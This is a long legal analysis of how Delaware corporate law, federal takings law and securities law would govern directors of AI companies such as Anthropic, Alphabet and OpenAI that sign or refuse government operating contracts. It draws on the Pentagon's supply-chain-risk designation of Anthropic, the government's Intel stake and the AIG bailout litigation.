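The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department the previous July, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

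Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept. Officials said that if it refused, they might designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. He also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision.

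President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon made the designation. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the government could use the act to force a company to change how its model behaves. The government would have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold, and Anthropic would have argued that Claude without those restrictions was a different product.

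Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

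Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that officials believed the contract allowed. His reasoning could make an operating contract harder to negotiate. A careful board would want the right to pause a model or withdraw it from harmful work, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee needs that right. But officials could see it as a sign that the supplier might fail them in a crisis. A company would be safer if the contract listed its grounds for stopping work, because using them would then be unlikely to surprise the government.

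### Why refusing also needs a defensible reason

Anthropic's refusal put far more than $200 million at risk. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, partly because firms that worked for the Pentagon might stop using Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections. A stockholder could challenge a costly refusal on the same legal grounds as a costly acceptance.

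Anthropic's directors could probably defend the company's refusal. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they could weigh the harm that surveillance or unreliable weapons might do to other people against the lost revenue, but they would need evidence that they had studied both. Press accounts attribute the refusal to Amodei, so a plaintiff would want to see what the board knew and whether it had considered the likely cost before the deadline.

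Alphabet's board would have to connect a similar refusal to its stockholders' interests. It could reasonably argue that engineers would leave, that foreign customers would distrust the company or that a fatal error by an autonomous weapon would damage its whole business. At OpenAI, a limit on the use of a model in weapons is probably a safety and security issue, which the directors must decide by considering only the Mission. They should then disregard a threat to the company's sales unless the losses would endanger the Mission.

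For an ordinary corporation, a threat can also make a bad contract easier to justify, because signing may spare stockholders a larger loss. Suppose officials hinted that they would blacklist Alphabet if it refused the no-fee contract, which would cost stockholders $15 billion over five years. If blacklisting would cost $40 billion, and the directors thought refusal would make it 40 percentage points more likely, signing would avoid an expected loss of $16 billion. The directors could then honestly accept a contract they would have had to reject without the threat.

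Such estimates are easy to inflate. Directors should allow for the chance that a court would cancel the punishment, as happened in San Francisco, but the Washington ruling shows that they cannot count on it. They should also consider that a government that gets one free laboratory by threatening a company may make further demands. And their purpose must be to protect the company from losses, not themselves.

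### The government's stake in Intel

An Intel stockholder is suing the company's directors for giving in to government pressure. In 2024 Intel won up to $7.8 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and up to $3 billion more for a secure facility to make military chips. The grant agreement gave the government no shares, and the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, wanted better terms.

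On August 7, 2025, Trump said that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately (Axios, *Trump demands Intel CEO resign, alleging conflicts over China ties*, 2025). Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump said he told Tan there that the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan agreed to consider it.

Intel's board met three times between August 14 and August 22. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that show how officials pressed the board to agree. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the directors could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. He also suggested that the administration's support could be valuable to Intel, for example in dealing with customers.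 The minutes recorded that the financial terms were not attractive as they stood. Two days later the directors approved the deal.

Intel issued 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of its stock, and the government released $8.9 billion in grants, or about $20.47 a share. The government also received a right to buy another 4.9% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business within five years. In return, the government freed Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its obligations under the main grant agreement and promised to vote its shares as the board recommended, with limited exceptions. Trump announced that the country had paid nothing for stock worth about $11 billion.

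Richard Paisner, an Intel stockholder, sued the directors and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf in March 2026. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, he alleges that the board gave in to extortion without considering alternatives and wasted the shares by exchanging them for money Intel had already earned or was entitled to. He argues that the agreement is void because no law let the government demand stock. He also objects that the voting promise strengthened the directors' own position. He asks the court to cancel the shares.

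The waste claim looks weak, partly because of figures in the complaint. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion under the main agreement and had applied for another $850 million that it had already earned. Much of the remaining $5.7 billion seems to have depended on construction milestones that Intel had not yet reached. Getting the money early and without most of the conditions had some value to Intel, which is usually enough to defeat a waste claim. Intel's lawyers also say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

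Paisner also claims that after Trump's attack on Tan, every director had reason to fear for their own reputation and future business, and so could not judge the deal independently. This is a loyalty claim, which exculpation does not cover. It is strongest against Tan, whose job was at stake. A court may hesitate to apply it to the rest of the board, because almost any director who dealt with a hostile president would then have a conflict of interest.

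Paisner also complains that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work, and that no lawyer had certified the deal as lawful. An AI company could easily avoid both criticisms. If officials threatened its chief executive, its independent directors should take over the talks, hire lawyers with no such commitments and get a written opinion on whether the government had the authority to make its demand.

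The Commerce Department moved the case from the Court of Chancery to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). In May, the defendants asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), and a hearing is due on December 10. AI investors who named a federal agency as a defendant would also risk losing access to the Delaware judges who specialise in directors' duties.

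### Who owns a claim against the government

Paisner's argument that the government had no authority to take shares has a precedent in the financial crisis of 2008. The insurer AIG was about to go bankrupt when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan. In exchange, the government received nearly 80% of the company. Starr International, a large stockholder run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, later sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States.

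Starr asked AIG to join the suit, but in January 2013 AIG's board refused and also declined to let Starr sue in the company's name. The request had caused public outrage because AIG had just finished repaying the rescue and was running advertisements to thank Americans for it. The court accepted the refusal as a business judgment, which left Starr with only the claims it could bring for itself and other stockholders.

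In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares. Lawyers call this an illegal exaction, meaning that the government took property without authority. But he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its stockholders would probably have lost everything. Starr appealed, seeking at least $18.3 billion, the sum the government had made by selling its stake, according to Mintz's *Federal Circuit rules Starr International lacks standing* (2017).

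The appeals court did not rule on damages. It held in 2017 that if the government had taken too much stock for its loan, it had injured AIG, and the stockholders had suffered only through their shares, so any compensation would go to the company. JURIST's *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017) quotes the court's conclusion that AIG had "exercised its business judgment and declined to prosecute this lawsuit". The court set aside Wheeler's finding of illegality along with the claim, so that finding is not binding precedent for Paisner. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records.

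If the government took an AI company's property, the claim for compensation would likewise belong to the company and not to its shareholders. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, which would probably include the weights of an unreleased model. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry during World War II, and the Court said the owner could also recover for customers it lost as a result. If officials ran Anthropic's commercial business for a year, the company's claim could therefore be very large.

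A company that signs an operating contract would have a much weaker claim, because courts are reluctant to find that the government took something the owner agreed to give. A board that yields to a threat without waiting for an order could lose the company's right to compensation, and might also lack the Defense Production Act's protection from damages. The board should ask officials to put their demand and its legal basis in writing. If they refuse, the company could state in the contract that it keeps any claim against the government, though officials might insist on a waiver.

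Directors may have good reasons not to sue, such as the cost of the case or the value of future government business. But directors who approved the deal are poorly placed to challenge it, because they would have to argue that they had accepted an unlawful demand. Investors at the three companies could not easily replace them with directors who would sue. A board that feared retaliation could wait to sue, because the Court of Federal Claims allows six years to bring a claim, longer than a presidential term.

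## Lawsuits by stockholders over the directors' decision

Investors who cannot vote out a company's directors can still sue them. Suppose a pension fund that owns Anthropic stock reads that the company has signed the no-fee contract, which would cost stockholders about $15 billion over five years, and suspects that the directors barely discussed the cost. The fund could sue, but many such suits end before a judge considers whether the suspicion is right, either because the plaintiff has too few facts or because the claim belongs to the company and the board does not want to pursue it.

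### Getting the company's records

The fund would have to put specific facts in its complaint before it gained any right to question witnesses. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute could help it find some of those facts, because it lets any stockholder, however small its stake, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The fund would need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, for example a press report that the board approved the contract in one short call. Believing that the contract was a bad idea would not be enough. If the company refused or did not reply within five business days, the fund could ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

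Delaware's legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Judges had previously decided case by case what a stockholder needed to see. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor have emails because Palantir had conducted much of the relevant business by email. The statute now lists the records stockholders can inspect, mostly formal ones such as board minutes, the papers directors received for their meetings and directors' independence questionnaires. The list also includes contracts made under section 122(18), so stockholders could read an operating contract if the government bought shares and used that section. Otherwise they would see it only if it was among the directors' meeting papers.

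To get emails, the fund would now have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were essential. If the company kept no minutes, the court could order it to produce records that serve the same function. But a company with good lawyers will have minutes that the lawyers wrote with a lawsuit in mind. If the only evidence that the directors did not believe the reasons in their minutes was in emails, the fund would probably not see it unless its suit survived a motion to dismiss.

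Inspecting the company's records is still worthwhile. In the MPower case, the plaintiffs' failure to ask for records counted against them when they argued that the directors had done no balancing. Omissions from the records can also help plaintiffs. If Anthropic's directors had received no estimate of the lost profit, the fund could state that as a fact in its complaint.

Stockholders could not use Section 220 to inspect classified papers, because federal law controls who may read them. The government could also ask a court to keep secret evidence out of the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Navy had been right to cancel a contract for a stealth aircraft, because the evidence was secret, and left both sides as they were when the suit began. If a court took the same approach in a stockholder suit, the operating contract would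 stay in force.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

An Alphabet investor with a single share can bring a derivative suit. Section 327 sets no minimum holding for ordinary corporations, according to Open Casebook, but the plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the challenged transaction. Someone who bought Alphabet shares after the board approved an operating contract could not sue on the company's behalf over that approval. Plaintiffs must also keep their shares until the case ends.

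Section 367 of the Delaware Code sets an extra requirement for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Before 2020 the section mentioned only derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) shows. It now also covers "any other type of action", so a small stockholder cannot avoid the minimum by suing in their own name.

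| Company and valuation | Value of 2% | Minimum holding to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its $83 offer price, about $1.1 trillion | $22 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |
| Anthropic on December 4, 2026, about $1.6 trillion | $32 billion | $2 million, or about 16,600 shares |
| OpenAI at the value implied by the Foundation's stake, about $770 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
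| OpenAI at its latest funding target, $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |

The Anthropic figures are based on 13.3 billion outstanding shares, the number implied by the holdings reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Press valuations of $1.5 trillion or more at the listing are higher, presumably because they include shares the company has yet to issue, such as those behind employees' options. By December 4 the stock was 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini.

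Almost any institutional investor in Anthropic could meet the $2 million minimum, as could 200 people with $10,000 each. Amazon, with 14.6% of the company, and Google, with 13.4%, could also meet it, because section 367 counts shares, not votes. But they are unlikely to sue, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google over the next decade, and Google's parent might want the laboratory contract for itself.

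OpenAI's 2% threshold would exclude nearly every stockholder. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so if that was still 26% of the company, 2% was worth about $15 billion. At the end of 2025, 2% was worth about $11 billion, based on the $140.2 billion value given for the Foundation's shares in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's reduced target for its next funding round, given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Microsoft could sue alone, and so could SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which held roughly 11% at the end of 2025. The Foundation could too, but it would be suing directors it had appointed.

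A stock market listing would cut the shareholding needed to sue OpenAI's directors to $2 million. Because the threshold applies on the day of the suit, an employee who owned shares when the board signed an operating contract could wait for the listing and then sue, provided the time limit had not run out. Investors who first bought shares in the listing would probably be too late to bring a derivative suit over a contract signed earlier. Signing just before going public would therefore give the board only limited protection.

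The threshold applies only to suits that enforce the balancing duty. An investor with ten shares could still allege that a director took a bribe or that the board had surrendered its authority. Defendants would try to widen the rule by arguing that any complaint about the contract's cost is really about balancing. Judges would probably look at the substance of each claim, and an investor who complained that the directors gave too little weight to profit would have to meet the 2% or $2 million threshold.

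### The board's right to decide first

Because a derivative claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to bring it. Asking the directors to sue is usually a mistake, because the fund would concede that they were fit to decide. A court would then treat a refusal as a business judgment, as in the AIG case. Most plaintiffs instead try to show that asking would have been futile.

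The current test for futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had planned to issue non-voting stock so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his shares and keep control. It dropped the plan after stockholders sued, and spent nearly $90 million on its own defence and the plaintiffs' lawyers. A union pension fund sued to recover the money from the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the fund had not first asked the board to bring the case.

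The court told judges to ask three questions about each director. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged wrongdoing? Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability for it? Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood of liability? If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the board, the plaintiff need not first ask the board to sue. At Alphabet that means five of ten directors, and at Anthropic four of seven if every seat is full.

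Exculpation makes the second question very hard to satisfy. The court held that directors do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for carelessness, even gross negligence, if the charter protects them from damages for it. If Anthropic's board approved the contract in ten minutes without reading it, a derivative suit over its carelessness alone would probably fail at this stage, even if the fund wanted only an injunction, which exculpation does not prevent.

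It seems that a plaintiff in most derivative suits over balancing would also have to ask the board to bring the claim first, however much stock the plaintiff owned, because Section 365(c) lets the usual exculpation clause protect directors who have no conflict of interest. No Delaware court is known to have applied Section 365(c) together with this demand requirement, but it is hard to see how a plaintiff could avoid making a demand without evidence of a conflict.

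A director's past government service is weak evidence of bias, because it is not a personal benefit and the officials on the other side of the contract would not normally gain personally from the deal. A plaintiff might still argue that a director such as Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and has served on OpenAI's board, could not judge a defence contract impartially. A director's pending application for a government post, or a consulting business that depends on the sponsoring agency, would be far better evidence.

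Stockholders can bring some claims directly, which avoids the demand rule. To decide whether a claim is direct, courts since *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004) have asked who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. In *Grimes v. Donald*, the Delaware Supreme Court treated an abdication claim as direct because the stockholder sought only a ruling that the agreement was invalid, not money for the company. An investor challenging the company-wide commitment could bring the same kind of claim. Direct claims also face an easier test on a motion to dismiss, since the facts alleged need only make it reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win.

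### Conflicts of interest and Senate Bill 21

A conflict of interest gives a plaintiff the best chance of winning damages, because it can defeat both exculpation and the business judgment rule. Sergey Brin owns an airship company, LTA Research. Suppose, purely as an example, that officials negotiating an operating contract with Alphabet also agreed to buy his airships. Brin would then receive a benefit that other stockholders did not. If the court found that Brin controlled Alphabet, perhaps together with Larry Page, the defendants might have to prove that the laboratory contract was fair to the company, which would be difficult given a projected loss of $14 billion.

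Senate Bill 21 gives the defendants several ways to avoid such a trial. If only some directors have a conflict, approval by informed, disinterested directors is enough. If most directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. If a controlling stockholder has the conflict, the company can use either an independent committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal or a vote of the disinterested stockholders. Previously, a controller generally needed both to get the protection of the business judgment rule. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* explains that one is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private.

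The act also made it harder to challenge a director's independence at a listed company. If the board has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standard, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in a deal to which he or she is not a party. Only substantial and specific facts can overcome that presumption. It would protect many directors of Alphabet and Anthropic, but OpenAI's directors do not yet have it. According to Not For Private Gain, two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Those ties might make them reluctant to oppose Sam Altman, but a plaintiff would still need to show what Altman personally gained from the contract.

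Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power producer Clearway Energy, sued over a $117 million purchase of assets from Clearway's controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of DGCL Amendments*. He argued that the legislature's new protections unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's power to do justice and wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) points out that a deal that meets the conditions is safe from injunctions as well as damages. The ruling concerned the conflict rules and did not consider the new limits on stockholders' access to company records.

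A committee protects a deal only if its members act in good faith and without gross negligence. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery stopped Cloudflare, an internet services company, from changing its stock in a way that would have preserved its founders' control. The court saw a reasonable chance that the committee behind the plan had been trying to please the founders rather than serve the company, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Investors in an AI company could make a similar argument about a committee that set out to please federal officials. Relying heavily on the decision would be risky for now, because the court has let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal, as Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports.

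### Claims that do not depend on a conflict

Lack of care is the easiest fault to describe to a judge. The fund would try to show that the directors had no estimate of the lost profit, or that nobody on the board had clearance to read the classified terms. Senior executives are more exposed to this claim than other directors. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies exculpate officers, but only from direct claims, so a chief executive who hid the cost from the board could owe damages in a derivative suit. The fund would still have to satisfy the demand rule, and an independent board could decide not to sue the chief executive.

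Bad faith requires much stronger evidence. In *Lyondell Chemical v. Ryan* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors who did too little to seek a better price would have acted in bad faith only if they "knowingly and completely failed" in their responsibilities. At Alphabet, a plaintiff's most useful evidence would be minutes showing that the directors expected a permanent loss to stockholders and approved the contract anyway for the good of the country. The same minutes would be much less damaging to directors at Anthropic or OpenAI, who may accept a loss for their company's named benefit. A PBC's directors would be in more danger if the minutes showed that they decided not to consider stockholders at all, even though their lawyers had told them they must. OpenAI's directors could answer that the company's charter required them to do so on a safety and security issue.

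Waste claims almost never succeed. In *Steiner v. Meyerson* (1995), Chancellor William Allen compared a genuine case of waste by honest, disinterested directors to the Loch Ness monster. Even the no-fee contract should survive a waste claim, unless the company also gave away a finished model or paid for the data centres and got nothing back.

A claim that a PBC's directors failed to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit would be strongest if the board's papers covered the public benefit at length and ignored stockholders. The directors could say that they knew the cost to stockholders without a paper on it. They would find it harder to explain a clause that put public direction first in every future decision. The safe harbour in section 365(b) protects informed, disinterested decisions, so the plaintiff would do better to focus on what the directors did not know when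 they signed. Arguing that they should have given profit more weight would probably fail.

Abdication is the only one of these claims that a plaintiff may be able to prove from the contract alone. If the contract gave officials the final decision on Alphabet's product releases or the choice of its chief executive, the plaintiff would not have to prove what the directors were thinking. The claim is weak against a contract that covers only the laboratory, but a judge could still strike out a single clause that gave officials too much control and leave the rest in force.

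An investor might also claim that the company needed a stockholder vote, which Delaware requires before a company disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. Two former stockholders of the chip designer Groq are suing its directors over a roughly $20 billion deal that gave Nvidia Groq's technology and engineers without a vote, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. An operating contract that lent the government a few hundred researchers and left the commercial business running would be very different from that deal. It would be more similar if nearly all of the company's senior researchers moved permanently to the laboratory.

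The table gives rough judgments of each claim's chances, assuming that the plaintiff owns enough stock and the charter has the usual exculpation clause.

| Claim | Against a laboratory contract | Against the company-wide commitment | Where it is most promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of care | Low | Low | Little difference |
| Conflict of interest | Fair, but only with proof of a personal benefit | Fair, but only with proof of a personal benefit | OpenAI, until it lists |
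| Bad faith | Low unless directors admit a lasting loss | Fair | Alphabet |
| Waste | Very low | Low | Alphabet |
| Failure to balance | Low | Fair | Anthropic |
| Abdication | Very low | High | All three |

### Why damages are unlikely

Even a plaintiff who won would recover little of a $14 billion loss, because the directors could not pay it and their insurance would cover only a small part. In 2021 the insurers of Boeing's directors paid $237.5 million to settle a derivative suit over the crashes of two 737 Max airliners. That was one of the largest settlements of its kind, but the same amount would cover less than 2% of the fee-paying contract's cost.

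Any money recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company, so an investor who owned $2 million of Anthropic stock would benefit by a few hundred dollars from a settlement of that size. Such suits exist mainly because lawyers take them for a share of what they win. Those lawyers will prefer cases with a clear conflict of interest, which defendants often settle once a judge refuses to dismiss them.

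Many settlements consist mostly of promises. In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit over its antitrust problems by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a new board committee. That committee would now examine the risks of an operating contract. A suit over the laboratory might end with a limit on how many researchers the company could lend, or a yearly report to the board on what the contract was costing. Stockholders might gain more from such terms than from the insurance money.

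### Stopping the contract before the company signs

An injunction before the contract is signed is a more realistic aim than damages, because it would prevent the loss and would not depend on what the directors could pay. The plaintiff would have to show that it had a reasonable probability of winning at trial, that the contract threatened harm that money could not repair, and that an injunction would do more good than harm. Exculpation, which makes damages so hard to get, would help the plaintiff show irreparable harm, because a court could not remedy the loss later if the directors could never be made to pay.

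The government's needs would weigh heavily on the third point. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted restrictions that a lower court had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales, chiefly because the Navy needed realistic practice. Delaware judges apply their own state's law, but they would be just as reluctant to delay a laboratory that officials described as urgent. An investor would do better to ask for a delay of a few weeks while the board obtained a proper cost estimate, or for the removal of one unlawful clause.

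Once the company has signed, the government has rights under the contract. In *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed an order that forced a company to look for other buyers after it signed a merger agreement, partly because the order took contract rights away from the other party, which had done nothing wrong. A Delaware judge has even less power over a federal agency than over a private company. The court could perhaps order the directors to stop performing the contract, but the government might then claim damages from the company, and stockholders would bear that loss too.

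Timing is therefore the main difficulty. A judge would probably call a lawsuit premature if an investor filed it before the board approved anything, but the company might sign within hours of the board's vote. Federal procedure could provide some warning, since the codified rules call for an agency planning a new FFRDC to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the Pentagon must also wait 60 days after reporting to Congress. An investor could use that time to prepare a complaint and ask the company to promise a week's notice before signing. The company could refuse, and there might be no warning of a secret project.

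An investor who misses that opportunity can still challenge the contract's terms later, but courts are slow. The fund that challenged Ken Moelis's control of his investment bank sued in March 2023 and lost its final appeal in January 2026. A case of similar length over a five-year laboratory contract would end after more than half of the money was gone. A decision to renew the contract would give investors a second chance to stop it.

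### The prospects at the three companies

Alphabet is the easiest of the three to sue. A plaintiff needs only one share, and the directors have no PBC safe harbour to protect a deliberate sacrifice of profit. But Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent, so the demand rule would probably defeat a suit over either version of the laboratory contract unless the directors had admitted that they expected a lasting loss. Such an admission is unlikely to appear in the minutes, because the directors will have had good legal advice. A side benefit to Page or Brin would improve the plaintiff's chances more than any argument about the fee, though a truly independent committee could still protect the deal.

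At Anthropic, the $2 million threshold excludes most individual investors but almost no institutions, and the fund in the example could meet it easily. The fund would find it harder to challenge the impartiality of the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Trustees with no money at stake chose these directors, who would have no obvious reason to favour the founders or the government. If the fund could not show that at least one of the four had a personal interest in the contract, it would probably have to rely on a direct claim. That claim would work much better against the company-wide commitment than against a contract for one laboratory.

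OpenAI's large investors could afford to sue but have reasons not to. Microsoft and SoftBank do other business with the company, and a public fight before a listing would hurt the value of their shares. OpenAI's smaller investors cannot bring a balancing suit, but they could still try to enforce the charter, because section 367 does not restrict suits of that kind. Suppose a former employee with a few thousand shares learned that the contract let officials overrule the company on safety. The employee could argue that this term broke the mission-only clause and ask the court to strike it out, without having to prove that stockholders had lost money. OpenAI would reply that the claim belonged to the company.

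## What investors can do outside a fiduciary suit

Federal securities law gives investors claims of their own, which they can bring without the board's approval. But these claims only protect investors against being misled, so someone who bought shares knowing that the company might give up profit for a public purpose cannot use them to challenge a decision to do so.

### Claims over a misleading prospectus

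Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sold under a registration statement recover money if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it should have included. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they checked the statement with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

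Anthropic's registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A section 11 claim over an operating contract would have to concern facts that already existed that day, so investors could not use section 11 if officials first raised the idea of a contract in 2027.

Investors paid about $93.5 billion for the shares in the offering, and together they could recover no more than that. The statute measures losses from the offer price, so nobody has a loss to claim while the stock is worth more than $83. The stock stood at about $120 on December 4 and would have had to fall 31% to reach $83. The fee-paying contract would cost stockholders only about $1 a share, so news of it would probably not cause such a fall unless investors expected the government to ask for much more.

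Plaintiffs must also show that their own shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Later buyers will find this difficult once employees and early investors have sold many shares that were not part of the offering.

### Claims over later statements

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 statute, covers false or misleading statements made at any time. It also applies to private sales, so it would protect someone who put money into OpenAI before its listing. The plaintiff must have bought or sold shares, so a long-standing investor who only kept theirs has no claim. The plaintiff must also have lost money because of the deception, and must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

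In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. Anthropic could therefore decline to comment on talks with the government. But it could not tell investors that all its best researchers were working on the next commercial model if it had already agreed to lend 200 of them to a government laboratory.

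Unfinished talks can be material too. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. The Supreme Court said that whether such talks are material depends on how likely the deal is and how much it would matter to the company. By that test, Anthropic would have more reason than Alphabet to be careful about what it said, because the fee-paying contract would take a much larger share of its profit.

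When a listed company signs a material contract outside its ordinary business, it must normally report the contract within four business days. Investors might still learn little about a secret laboratory, because SEC rules keep classified information out of public filings.

### What the companies have already disclosed

Anthropic has warned investors about most of what an operating contract might involve. It has described the balancing duty and the trust's powers, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that it also warned in its prospectus that voting stockholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks and lists possible nationalisation among the political ones. These warnings would undercut most claims that the prospectus misled buyers.

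Alphabet's investors have had a weaker warning. Before Google's 2004 listing, its founders wrote that the company might do things for the good of the world even if the near-term financial returns were not obvious. That statement does not cover a loss the directors expect to be permanent.

General risk warnings do not protect a company that hides specific facts. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the data of people using its social network, Google+. The next quarterly reports from its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors' claims over those reports to proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Similarly, a warning that the government might one day seek control of an AI company would be misleading if officials had already sent the company draft terms.

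The most damaging evidence for Anthropic would be that, by November 18, its board had agreed to the main terms of an operating contract or had received a written threat of consequences for refusing. An internal estimate that the contract would delay the next model by a year would also help a plaintiff, particularly if the prospectus had given a more optimistic account.

A successful suit would not cancel the contract. The company and its insurers would pay damages to people who bought shares during the period the suit covers, and the remaining stockholders would bear part of the cost.

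### Where investors may sue

Delaware lets a company's charter or bylaws require stockholders to bring suits about directors' duties in Delaware. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court also allowed clauses that send section 11 claims to federal court. Investors can bring Rule 10b-5 claims only in federal court, with or without such a clause.

Newly listed companies usually adopt both clauses, so Anthropic's investors should check for them in the charter and bylaws it filed with its registration statement. OpenAI may well add them before it lists. Investors have brought large derivative suits against Alphabet's directors in California, including the antitrust case that the company settled in 2025.

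The SEC said in September 2025 that it would no longer delay the listing of companies with clauses that force investors into arbitration. But Delaware had just amended its statute to require that such clauses let stockholders sue in at least one court in the state, which seems to rule out compulsory arbitration at all three companies.

### What the largest investors negotiated

No public document gives Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's government contracts. The terms the companies announced in October 2025 let OpenAI offer its models to American national security customers through any cloud provider, so Microsoft could not object merely because the government used a competitor's data centres.

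Those terms also let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If the laboratory improved one of OpenAI's models with classified data, Microsoft might claim a right to the improved version, a claim officials would never accept. OpenAI might then need Microsoft to give up part of its licence, and Microsoft could ask for something in return.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, giving the buyer votes that Amazon and Google cannot use themselves.

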